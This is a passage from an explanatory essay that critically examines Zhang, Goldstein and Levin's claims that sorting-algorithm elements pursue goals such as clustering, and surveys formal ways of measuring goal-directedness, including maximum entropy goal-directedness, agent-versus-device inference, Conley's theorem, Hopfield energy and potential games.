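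Bubble elements also do not get round an obstacle that cannot move, just as James's iron filings stay pressed against their card. Nothing can pass an element that cannot be swapped, so it divides the list into compartments that sort themselves separately. The published counts of errors, the places where neighbours are still in the wrong order at the end of a run, fit this closely. If a frozen element has k others on its left, then after they have sorted themselves, it is in the wrong order with its left-hand neighbour unless it is larger than all k, which has a chance of 1/(k + 1). Averaged over a hundred possible positions, that chance is about 5%, and the same holds on the right, so one frozen element should leave about 1.90 errors. The same calculation gives 3.67 errors for two frozen elements and 5.35 for three. Zhang and colleagues report 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37.

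The results for frozen elements that others can push along are harder to understand. These are the same as the passive elements in the three-number example, and they can leave an error only where two of them are next to each other. Three such elements can therefore leave at most two errors, but the paper reports an average of 2.64. Either the runs stopped too early or the program does something that the paper doesn't describe.

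Selection elements can jump over an obstacle. In the paper's illustration, an element goes to the fourth position because a frozen element occupies the third. The element does take a detour, but under the selection rule it would already try the next position if a smaller number occupied its target.

The choice of measure does not explain one remaining trend. Zhang and colleagues score delayed gratification by dividing the order a list gains after a retreat by the order it lost in the retreat. In bubble lists, this score rose from 0.24 with no frozen elements to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. In insertion lists, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. The researchers conclude that the lists backtrack more when they meet frozen elements, and that this rules out random wandering.

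However, the score is a ratio, so it can rise because the gains get larger or because the retreats get smaller. It also rose in the traditional versions, where a single controller moves all the numbers, so the rise doesn't depend on elements acting for themselves. Selection, the one rule with an obvious way round an obstacle, showed no clear trend. To explain the trend, someone would need to report the sizes of the gains and retreats separately, and compare them with lists that make legal swaps in random order around the same frozen elements. Until then, the trend isn't evidence that the elements were pursuing a goal.

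### Side quests and a space of patterns

Once the starting list and the order of turns are fixed, the rules determine every swap, although none of them is about clustering. Levin calls the clustering a "side quest" that the algorithm neither forbids nor prescribes, and that fills the gaps between the things the algorithm has to do. But under these fixed conditions, the rules leave no such gaps. Even when repeated numbers allow many sorted arrangements, the rules and the timing determine which one the list reaches.

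He also has a much broader theory about where such behaviour comes from. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he objects that people who call something "emergent" often mean only that it surprised them, and then have nothing better to do than write it down in a "big book of emergence". He prefers to assume that these patterns belong to a structured space, as many mathematicians think mathematical truths do, and that cells, robots and simple machines are interfaces through which the patterns reach the physical world. He thinks some of the patterns in this space are kinds of minds. In his talk to roboticists, he acknowledges that the model is very unconventional and says he isn't claiming that his collaborators endorse it.

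Levin's complaint about "emergence" is fair, since labeling a result a surprise doesn't explain it. But besides listing surprises or positing a space of patterns, people can work out why a particular result occurs. In the three-number example, a few lines of reasoning explain the rise from 2/3 to 5/6, so it no longer needs to be listed as a surprise. Levin could answer that those lines describe a small region of his space. In that case, mapping the space is what mathematicians already do, and it gives no reason to expect a cluster to re-form after someone breaks it up.

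### Energy, surprise and short descriptions

Levin asked Friston whether elements might "prefer" neighbours of their own type because they are more predictable. Friston is known for the free energy principle, which describes self-organising systems as if they were minimising a quantity related to surprise. He thought the clustering could be described that way, and Solms later arrived at the same idea independently. More concretely, Friston suggested writing down an energy function that sorting minimises, perhaps the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring numbers.

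Friston said he was inventing much of this on the spot, and that function does not work. It scores both 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1 as 3, so the first swap in a reversed bubble list raises the energy to 6 or 9, depending on which pair swaps. The number of inversions is a better candidate for bubble lists. Neither function includes the elements' types, so neither could explain clustering by itself. He allowed for this, saying that different rules might minimise different functions, or might share one and differ in the sequence of moves. In the three-number example, the rules share an energy function but differ in timing, so his second suggestion comes close to the speed explanation.

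Reduced surprise is harder to connect to the code. A bubble element has no memory, so it treats a neighbour it has met ten times exactly like a new one. A selection element does remember its target position, but only the other elements' numbers change that target. Levin told Solms that his group was testing how many interactions elements have before they cluster, in case they need time to recognise their own kind. Bubble and insertion elements have nowhere to store the result of such an encounter. If clustering did increase with the number of encounters, it could simply be because encounters accumulate as sorting proceeds.

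Friston claims less for his principle than the story suggests. He told Levin that it only describes things that organise themselves, and that describing them in terms of purposes is optional, though it may be useful in conversation. On that reading, the principle is compatible with clustering being a by-product.

Adam Goldstein, the paper's second author, looked at the list as a whole. Clustered types have a shorter description, such as "five of this type, then three of that". He wondered whether self-organising systems tend to shorten their own descriptions. Levin objected that the types are irrelevant once the numbers are in order. Goldstein replied that Levin was assuming the observer knows the list has finished moving. This seems right, because the types affect what an unfinished list does next.

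The size of the savings counts against his idea more than Levin's objection does. Listing the types of a hundred elements in order takes about 100 bits, or about 86 at an aggregation value of 0.72, so clustering saves about 14 bits. Sorting the numbers saves around 525 bits, and unlike the saving on types, this saving lasts. Clustering also saves nothing if the list is described in another way. Each number keeps its type throughout, so the description can be a fixed table of each number's type, followed by the current order of the numbers. The table is as long at the peak of clustering as it is at the start.

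### Was it a different system all along?

In the ToKCast podcast episode *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, Brett Hall (2026) criticised the claim that well-known algorithms had been behaving strangely and nobody had bothered to look. A listener, vladiim, took up the criticism in a forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, arguing that researchers are no longer studying the textbook algorithm once each element acts for itself, and that simulations of many interacting agents have been producing unexpected patterns since the Game of Life.

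This is a good objection to the way people have presented the clustering. Ordinary bubble sort has one controller and no types to mix, so there was no clustering in it for generations of students to overlook. But Zhang and colleagues state openly that they changed the algorithms, and they also report delayed gratification in the traditional versions, which the objection does not cover. The objection also leaves open whether the altered system seeks anything.

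vladiim adds that agents with different local strategies will of course segregate. There is no "of course" about it. In the three-number example, when the active element is the 2, the average number of matching pairs falls from 2/3 to 1/2 while it moves. The overall average rises only because the cases with an active 1 or 3 outweigh these. Different behaviour can scatter types as well as gather them, and someone has to work out which it will do.

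### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be to run one rule at two speeds. All hundred elements would follow the bubble rule, and a randomly labeled half would get ten turns for every turn the others get. The experiment would then be repeated with other ratios. If clustering grows with the ratio and drops to the level of the labels-only control when the speeds are equal, speed is a sufficient cause in a list of realistic size. The experiment would also show whether a difference in speed can produce excesses as large as 0.12, which an example with three numbers cannot show.

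The converse test keeps the rules different and equalises their speeds. At each step a coin toss could choose the type, and the program could then make one of the swaps open to that type. This should work reasonably well for bubble and selection. It is awkward for insertion, because waiting is part of the rule, and removing the wait would change what the experimenter is testing. If clustering disappeared, the difference in speed must have been necessary. If it persisted, the next explanation to consider would be some other difference between the rules, such as selection's long jumps, and only then seeking.

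An experimenter could break up the clusters mid-run by reassigning the types at random when clustering peaks, leaving the numbers where they are. Some clustering would probably return, but the speed explanation also predicts that, because fast and slow elements would still have sorting to do. A more informative test would start some lists with much more clustering than usual and others with none, at the same stage of sorting. Clustering should approach a set level, such as 0.69, from both sides only if the elements seek that level. Adding noise to the numbers, as Friston suggested, would help because the sorting would never finish, leaving time for any preferred level to appear.

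One version of this test needs no computer. We start with a finished list of repeated numbers, in which clusters remain and sorting no longer separates them. We then shuffle the ten fives among themselves, and do the same for every other number, so that the types are in random order again. The numbers are still sorted, so under the rules as Zhang and colleagues describe them, no element swaps and the clusters do not come back.

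## If every behaviour maximises something, can goal-seeking be measured?

Someone determined to find a goal in that motionless list could say that its goal now is to stay as it is, and that while it was sorting, its goal was to make exactly the swaps it made. No experiment could refute either claim, because each defines the goal as whatever the list did.

A *utility function* scores outcomes, and people use one to state what a system is supposed to be maximising. For any behaviour, we can write a utility function that it maximises. If we give a score of 1 to any history in which the list makes the swaps its rules produce, and 0 to every other history, the list will always get the top score. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which maximises a function that returns 1 as long as it twitches exactly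 as it does.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this fact to argue against inferring goals from the mathematics of rational choice. The argument has two premises:

1. Whatever a system does, its behaviour maximises some utility function.
2. Some behaviour is not goal-directed.

So maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The reply *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's argument as sound but adds that Shah overlooks a link between consistent preferences and goals.

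The function that copies a system's history proves the first premise. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a function giving every outcome the same score also proves it, because anything the system does then scores as well as anything else. A function can fit because it is so specific that it matches only one behaviour or so vague that it matches all of them. The second premise depends on how people use the word "goal-directed". Someone could reject the premise and apply the word to all behaviour, but then it would no longer distinguish anything, which was Nagel's worry about marbles.

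The premise that every behaviour maximises something holds only if people may choose the function after seeing the behaviour, and may let it refer to the system's own moves. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin asked a narrower question about how the types in a list are arranged, and most lists do not maximise clustering. In a sorted list with repeated numbers, someone could usually raise the aggregation value by rearranging the types within each run of equal numbers, while keeping the list sorted. The claim that the lists maximise clustering is worth testing because it could be false.

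McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a version of the first premise that covers beliefs as well as goals. They pair a system with an imagined environment, in which an event called success may happen at any step. The system counts as pursuing success if no other behaviour would make success more likely to happen at least once. Every system passes this test for some imagined environment, if only a trivial one in which its behaviour makes no difference. A deterministic system also has an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. A system that tosses coins does not, because if tossing a coin is optimal, then so is always choosing heads. The sorting lists are deterministic once the order of turns is fixed, so some description in terms of goals and beliefs fits them and nothing else, but we learn nothing about them from it.

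### A quantity that always falls

A similar result holds for systems that change under a fixed rule. *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (Norton, 1995) proposes that title for a theorem by Charles Conley, which applies to any continuous rule on a suitably bounded space of states. The theorem divides the states into two parts. From a state in the first part, the system can return to where it started if we allow errors along the way, however small. Everywhere else, it moves one way only, and a single quantity, called a complete Lyapunov function, falls at every step. Finding that a system always lowers some quantity may therefore show only what the theorem already guarantees.

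If a system eventually settles, we can write down such a quantity without the theorem by counting the ticks left until it does. For the damaged glider that turned into a beehive, the count runs 3, 2, 1, 0. The pattern minimises this count, but so does every other system that settles.

In some systems, the guaranteed quantity never changes. In one of Norton's examples, points move round a circle, up the right-hand side and down the left. Each point approaches a resting place at the top or the bottom, but even the slightest nudge past it sends the point on round. With such nudges, every point can return to its start, so the Lyapunov function has the same value everywhere, like a utility function that scores all outcomes equally.

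The number of inversions in a bubble list also falls with every swap, but it is more informative than a count of remaining ticks, which requires already knowing what the list will do. Anyone can count the inversions by looking at the list.

### When a goal is worth attributing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answers the triviality problem by asking whether attributing a goal is useful. In his terms, someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its construction and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. The intentional stance is justified when it predicts better, or equally well with much less effort.

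Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so we may as well use Newton's laws from the start. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a program that plays the board game Go, a description of the goal is much shorter than a description of the mechanism. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it is a long list of numbers that look arbitrary, but "it wants to win" is four words long. The network only reacts to the current position, so a goal can help us predict a system even if nothing inside it is planning.

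This answer deals with both kinds of trivial function. A function that copies a behaviour has to contain a description of that behaviour, so it is no shorter than the description. A function that scores everything equally is short but predicts nothing.

Stephen Wolfram, who studies very simple programs, takes a similar view in *Possible purposes [for systems]*. He writes that people generally speak of a purpose only when it gives them a simpler description than the behaviour itself, and that what counts as simple depends on the framework they are using. The digits of π have a short description in traditional mathematics, but someone without that mathematics would see no purpose in a machine that printed them. Rule 30 is a one-line rule for repeatedly colouring a row of cells black or white, and he says only someone who studies such programs would think that producing its irregular central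 column might be a purpose. Similarly, the clustering in the sorting lists has a short description because Zhang and his colleagues invented the aggregation value. Someone with a different measure might have found a different "goal" in the same runs.

Good prediction is not always enough to favour a goal, either. Physicists can calculate a thrown stone's path step by step from the forces on it, or they can find the path that, in ordinary cases, minimises a quantity called the action, and both methods give the same parabola. Wolfram Science's *Teleology* observes that any such constraint on a physical system can be viewed as a kind of purpose, whereas explicit rules, which state only what happens next, need no purpose. The stone's "desire" to reach the ground fails Dennett's test because it predicts too little, while a "desire" to minimise the action predicts the path perfectly but no better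 than the mechanical account does.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks for consistency instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state of its world. A machine passes the check if we can read its internal states as beliefs about such a world, and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs. This is stricter than matching behaviour alone, because the internal states must fit the interpretation too. But it still doesn't single out one goal. McGregor and his colleagues note that when such an interpretation exists, it is not unique.

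### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps.

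1. Choose the decision, the outcome and a utility function. Here the decision is left or right, and the utility U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence, assuming that it is otherwise as random as possible. This assumption, called maximum entropy, avoids adding habits for which we have no evidence. For a single choice, the probability of taking option d in situation s is

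   p(d | s) = e^(βU(d, s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′, s))

   where U(d, s) is the utility to expect from option d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β stands for competence. If β is 0, the mouse tosses a coin, and as β grows, it almost always goes to the cheese.

3. Compare these predictions with pure guessing. With n options, guessing gives each of them a probability of 1/n, so the gain from one decision is log p(d | s) − log(1/n). Average this over what the mouse really does.

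4. Keep the highest average that any value of β gives.

When a system makes a series of decisions, the gains are added up, so the whole formula is

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log p(decision | situation) − log(1/n)]

and a more elaborate calculation replaces the formula in step 2, since each decision affects later ones.

With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. This is what different levels of assumed competence give for the 80% mouse:

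| Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Average gain in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.21 |
| 99% | −0.34 |

The best prediction is 80%, which gives a gain of 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. MacDermott and his colleagues use natural logarithms, so they give the same result as 0.19. Overconfident predictions do badly because the occasional surprise lowers the average gain so much. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

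β may also be negative, which describes a mouse that avoids cheese. A mouse that goes the wrong way 80% of the time therefore scores 0.28 bits as well. MacDermott and his colleagues accept this, since consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and mention that one could attach a minus sign to such scores. Anyone who used MEG on the sorting lists would need that sign, because otherwise lists that scattered their types would score as highly as lists that gathered them.

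The score measures how strongly the behaviour counts as evidence against chance, and this evidence accumulates with each choice. A hundred independent choices by the 80% mouse provide about 28 bits, or odds of more than 200 million to one against coin-tossing. Yet the mouse is no better at finding cheese than it was on the first trial, and a toy mouse steered by a weak magnet could produce the same odds. Large odds show that the tendency is real, but not that it is strong or that the mouse is planning.

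Short records need some care because choosing the best β after seeing the data pushes the average over observed runs upwards, although MacDermott and his colleagues describe that average as an unbiased estimate. By the usual approximation, a hundred tosses of a fair coin will score about 0.7 bits in total instead of 0. The error is small for one utility function but grows if we try many.

### Unknown goals and impossible ones

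If we don't know the goal, we can choose an outcome, calculate MEG for every utility function of that outcome, and keep the highest score. For the mouse, only three functions matter: one that favours cheese, one that favours its absence and one that is indifferent. Larger problems have too many functions to try in turn, so MacDermott and his colleagues represent them with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the prediction. This search may miss the best function, so its result is a lower bound on the true score.

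The outcome must not include the system's own actions. Otherwise, a broad enough class of functions includes one that rewards exactly what the system does, and every deterministic system gets the maximum score. They therefore think it would be uninformative to score a language model's goal-seeking on the text it writes.

They tested the method in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to get from one corner to another without stepping on the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they made its moves more random, the score fell towards zero, both for the intended goal and in the search over other goals. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four, and computed the best behaviour for each version. Although the agent always behaved optimally, its score for the intended goal fell, because many behaviours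 achieve an easy goal by accident. The search over other goals still gave a high score because it found a narrower goal, reaching the nearest target squares, which predicted the agent's path better than the intended goal did.

A system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. Suppose a mouse turns left whenever it rains and right whenever it is dry. Neither turn changes the weather, so both have the same utility for any goal about the weather. The formula in step 2 then gives each turn a probability of 50%, whatever β is, which is no better than guessing. The measure therefore rules out goals that only correlate with what a system does.

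The measure does not separate ends from means. MacDermott and his colleagues prove that if a system can influence one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the final one. For example, if a thermostat can affect people's comfort only through the temperature, it will score at least as high for temperature as for comfort, whichever its designer cared about.

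### Agent or device?

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, which is a weak opponent. Orseau, McGill and Legg instead compare agents with devices, systems that we describe directly by how they respond to their inputs. They start by giving each description a probability of one half, calculate how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

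In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device looks up its next move in a table, using only its last move and what is in the square ahead, so there are about 280 trillion possible tables. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. One calculation averages over all possible devices, and the other over all possible agents.

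A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classed as a device, by odds of more than 200 million to one. One that went straight to the magenta balloon was classed as an agent, by about 940 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough, was also classed as an agent because its route was hard to explain in any other way. One that followed the walls was classed as a device because "turn right at a wall" described its behaviour better than a goal of avoiding walls did.

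The result depends on which agents and devices the calculation includes. One triangle headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. When the calculation included only agents that keep the same goal throughout, the device description was much more probable. When it included agents that can change goals, the agent description was favoured by an even wider margin for the same path. Another triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. But neither description was good. The calculation left out the hypothesis that each step was a random choice among four directions, which would have made the path at least twenty times as probable as the device description did.

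Orseau and his colleagues also consider an ideal version that includes every computable device and favours those with short programs. Any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a program that works out the best action for a goal, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of that program. They suggest also counting computation time, which would penalise devices for planning. But their agents' planning time isn't counted, which could make everything look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty for agents. The behaviour itself doesn't determine how large this penalty should be.

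### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Abel and his colleagues think this kind of choice is unavoidable. Under the definition they adopt, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to reach it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on the observer's frame of reference. We can count a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables we put in the causal model. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and we need some principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless. A system that follows a fixed table of responses is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the table.

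The boundary of a system is hard to draw even in simple artificial worlds. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, found no accepted formal way to identify the individual things in a class of systems that includes the Game of Life. Methods that identify gliders one tick at a time cannot determine whether a glider that emerges from a collision between two gliders is one of the originals. In the sorting lists, where only the elements have rules but clustering is a property of the whole list, the system could be one element, all the elements of one type or the whole list.

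One reply is that a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be measurable. Speed depends on the frame, but two people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. The comparison is limited because physicists know exactly how to convert a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and his colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet defined a frame for agency mathematically. They suggest that Dennett's criterion could become a rule for choosing the frame that predicts or explains best.

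Another reply is to test whether the system adapts when its circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* describes a rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, whereas an agent with the goal of reducing the flow would adapt, much as in the earlier tests with blocked routes and moved targets. This test rules out many trivial goals, although the result still depends on which variables the experimenter includes, as Abel and his colleagues point out.

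### No cheese, two mice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise MEG using variations on its own example. If the cheese is removed, a mouse that searches every corner and a mouse that wanders about both score zero, because neither can get any cheese. They conclude that the measure fails to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. They make a similar point with a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes.

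MacDermott and his colleagues give a partial answer, which is that the score measures evidence, and a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent. An experimenter can also put the cheese back. McGregor and his colleagues' framework offers a more ambitious answer, since the imagined environment need not be the real one. The searching mouse may be behaving optimally for a corridor that might contain cheese, so we can attribute the goal together with a false belief. But if we can invent beliefs freely, every system passes their test, so anyone who uses it has to limit which beliefs are allowed.

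Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or just to stop being hungry? We can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition, and the new goal may fit the old observations equally well. MacDermott's experiment with the enlarged target is an example, since the search selected a narrower goal over the intended one. We can distinguish some of these goals by experiment, for example by offering the mouse different food. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every situation we could create, it makes no practical difference which one we attribute. But some situations will always remain untested, and those may be the ones that worry a designer.

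They then add a second mouse. Each mouse observes the other's decision and both decide at once, so each decision depends on the other, and the causal diagram contains a loop that MEG cannot handle. Game theory offers ways round this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The problem is serious for mice that reason about each other, but less so for sorting elements, which respond to where their neighbours already are. If we give each step its own variables, every decision depends only on earlier ones and the loop disappears, but the diagram then has to cover a hundred elements and thousands of steps.

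Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that the same goal can be built into networks in many different ways, though they allow that the program may have been unsuited to the job. They accept that goal-seeking scores can be useful tools if people state the assumptions behind them, but deny that the scores reveal an objective property of the system.

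### Ruling agents out

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, want to keep agency objective. They object that if it depended on the observer's frame, it would be a property of the perspective and not of the system. They start from how a system processes information and distinguish three classes:

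- Class I systems respond to the present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory, but the rule by which they respond stays fixed.
- Class III systems change their own rule in response to what they have done.

They claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that every Class III system is one. To tell the classes apart, they feed each system a regularly repeating signal and plot its output against its input. In their simulations, the points for a thermostat without memory fall on two fixed lines, one for on and one for off, regardless of earlier inputs. A system with memory traces a loop, because its output also depends on what came before. If the system is adapting, the loop drifts over time.

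This adds a test of mechanism that doesn't require guessing a goal, and it could rule systems out with little effort. Bubble elements have no memory, selection elements remember a target position, and neither type ever changes its rule, so neither could be an agent by this standard.

But the hierarchy does not identify what a system is pursuing, and its authors say they do not try to measure adaptivity precisely. They also classify the standard example, the thermostat, oddly, putting classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers generally use both names for the same kind of control. The thermostat in their simulation switches on and off at fixed times whatever its input is, so it is more like a heater on a timer.

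The hierarchy also depends on the frame of reference. In a Class III system, a second rule determines how the first one changes. If the second rule is fixed, we can count the first as part of the system's memory, and the whole becomes a Class II system that behaves in exactly the same way. Whether it adapts then depends on what we call the rule and what we call the memory, as Abel and his colleagues would expect.

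### What the number compares

The experimenters chose the triangle's moves in Orseau's grid, so its path to the magenta balloon would have received the same score whether or not the triangle contained anything that could plan. Such a score compares two stated explanations of behaviour observed under particular conditions. It cannot prove that the system has an inner aim, and it may change when the conditions do. MacDermott and his colleagues warn that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different surroundings.

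The choice of rival explanation matters most for the sorting lists. Suppose, for illustration, that when a list could make either a swap that increases clustering or one that reduces it, it increases clustering 55% of the time. MEG would be about 0.007 bits per swap. Over 1,000 such swaps, that would come to about 7 bits, or odds of 150 to one in favour of a clustering goal over random choice. But suppose that lists in which every element follows the same rule, with half the elements running faster, also increase clustering in 55% of those cases. The difference in speed would then predict the swaps just as well as the goal does, and the odds between those two explanations would stay at one to one however many swaps were recorded.

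## Can the quantity that a rule increases be worked out in advance?

MEG and the comparison between agents and devices both start from a record of what a system has done. For some systems we don't need a record, because we can work out from the rule a quantity that increases with every move the rule allows. Mathematicians call this quantity a *potential function*. Some potentials decrease instead, like the number of inversions in a list being bubble sorted, but putting a minus sign in front of them makes them increase.

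### Copying the majority

Suppose each element in a network is red or blue. The elements take turns, in any order, and each switches to the colour of most of its neighbours, or keeps its own colour if there is a tie. A link agrees if it joins two elements of the same colour, and disagrees otherwise. If a blue element has three red neighbours and two blue ones, two of its links agree and three disagree. After it turns red, three agree and two disagree. No other links are affected, so the network gains one agreeing link. Because an element changes only if more than half of its neighbours have the other colour, every change increases the number of agreeing links.

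This gives a forecast without a simulation. In a network with 100 links, at most 100 changes of colour can occur before the network stops for good, whatever order the elements change in. But the forecast doesn't include the final arrangement of colours. Suppose three red elements form a triangle, three blue elements form another, and a single link joins the triangles. Six of the seven links agree. All seven would agree if every element had the same colour, but each element already has the colour of most of its neighbours, so none changes. An observer who worked out the potential and concluded that all the elements would end up the same colour would be wrong.

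It also matters whether the elements take turns. If two linked elements, one red and one blue, copy each other at the same moment, they swap colours forever and never agree. Goles and Olivos, and independently Poljak and Sura, proved a theorem about such cases. *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata* (2017) applies it to majority networks, showing that with simultaneous updates they always end either at rest or alternating between two states. A different potential explains this, the number of mismatches between each element's colour in one round and its neighbours' colours in the next. *On the Voting Time of the Deterministic Majority Process* (2015) proves that this number falls until the alternation begins. In the swapping pair, it is zero from the start. So the right quantity depends on the timing as well as on what each element copies, and we may need two successive states to calculate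 it.

### Energy and symmetric connections

The same idea explains how a network of very simple neurons can store memories. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described neurons that are either on, with a value V of 1, or off, with a value of 0. The number Tᵢⱼ is the strength with which neuron j affects neuron i. At random moments, neuron i adds up TᵢⱼVⱼ over all the other neurons, then turns on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. Hopfield defined the energy of the network as

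E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of different neurons, in both orders. If neuron i changes by ΔVᵢ, the energy changes by

ΔE = −ΔVᵢ Σ TᵢⱼVⱼ

A positive total can only turn the neuron on, and a negative total can only turn it off. So any change ΔVᵢ has the same sign as the total, and the energy falls.

The second formula holds only if the connections are symmetric, meaning that Tᵢⱼ equals Tⱼᵢ. The energy includes both the effect of neuron j on neuron i and the effect of i on j, but i's rule uses only the first. If the two effects are equal, a change that lowers one part of the energy lowers the other by the same amount. If they differ, the other part may rise by more than the first falls. In an extreme case, neuron A copies B while B does the opposite of A. If both are off at first, B turns on, A turns on, B turns off, and A turns off, which returns the pair to its starting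 state. No quantity can fall with every move and also return to its starting value, so this pair has no potential.

Asymmetry isn't always so disruptive. Hopfield also ran networks of 30 neurons with random connection strengths between −1 and 1, so that Tᵢⱼ and Tⱼᵢ were unrelated. Most often they still reached a stable state, and 50 starts of a single network would all lead to two or three outcomes. Occasionally a network settled into a simple cycle, and some wandered within a small region. Hopfield explained this by splitting the change in energy into a part that is always negative and a part that averages zero if the connections are random. The second part acts like noise on top of a downward trend, so the energy is then a useful guide even though it is not strictly a potential function.

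To store a pattern, Hopfield set the connections so that the pattern became a low point of the energy, which made it an attractor. The network can then complete a damaged version of the pattern by moving to states of lower energy. Storing patterns also creates low points that the designer did not choose. If a pattern is stable, so is its opposite, with every neuron reversed. Hopfield could tell this from the symmetry of the rule without running the network. Five stored patterns therefore give ten stable states. In networks of 30 neurons, about 85% of runs from random starts ended in one of those ten, and another 5% ended very close to one. The remaining 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". These unintended attractors are harder to list than the opposites, so we can know exactly which quantity a rule lowers without knowing all of its low points.

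### Two players who each want more

Potential functions also exist for people who care only about their own payoffs. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed this idea in 1996. In an exact potential game, there is a quantity P, calculated from everyone's choices, such that whenever one player switches and the others stay put,

change in P = change in that player's own payoff

The prisoner's dilemma is one of these games. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If P is 0 when both cooperate, it rises to 2 when the first player switches to defection, because that player gains 5 − 3 = 2. If the second player then switches, P rises to 3, because that player gains 1 − 0 = 1.

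| Choices | Payoffs | Total payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the first defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the second player switches first, the gains are still 2 and then 1, so P reaches 3 in either order. Each player follows the rule "improve your own payoff", and together they raise P, which neither is thinking about, while their total payoff falls by two thirds. Anyone with the payoff table can predict this before the game begins.

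The two routes do not always give the same total. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which every switch to defection gains exactly 1, so the potential is the number of defectors. Yildiz then raises the second player's payoff for mutual defection by 1. If the first player switches first, the gains are now 1 and 2, for a total of 3. If the second player switches first, they are 1 and 1, for a total of 2. An exact potential would have to rise by both 3 and 2 between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so none exists. The number of defectors still rises with every switch that benefits the player who makes it, so it is an ordinal potential, which matches the direction of each gain but not necessarily its size.

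### A city that nobody likes

In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, individual choices lead to a result that few of the individuals would choose. *Aging effects in Schelling segregation model* describes the original version, in which agents of two colours start at random places on a chessboard with some empty squares. An agent is dissatisfied if more than half of its eight nearest neighbours have the other colour, and dissatisfied agents move to places that satisfy them. The colours separate, although every agent would accept an evenly mixed neighbourhood.

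Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009), in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*, solved a simpler version exactly. It has only one kind of agent, and agents care about how crowded their block is. The city in their illustration has 36 blocks of 100 flats and 1,800 agents, enough to fill half the flats. An agent's satisfaction is close to 0 in an almost empty block, rises steadily to 1 in a half-full block, and falls to 0.5 in a full one. At each step, the program picks a random agent and a random vacant flat in another block. The agent moves there with probability

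1 / (1 + e^(−Δu/T))

where Δu is how much satisfaction the agent would gain and T is the amount of noise. With little noise, agents nearly always accept a clear gain and refuse a clear loss, but they sometimes accept a very small loss.

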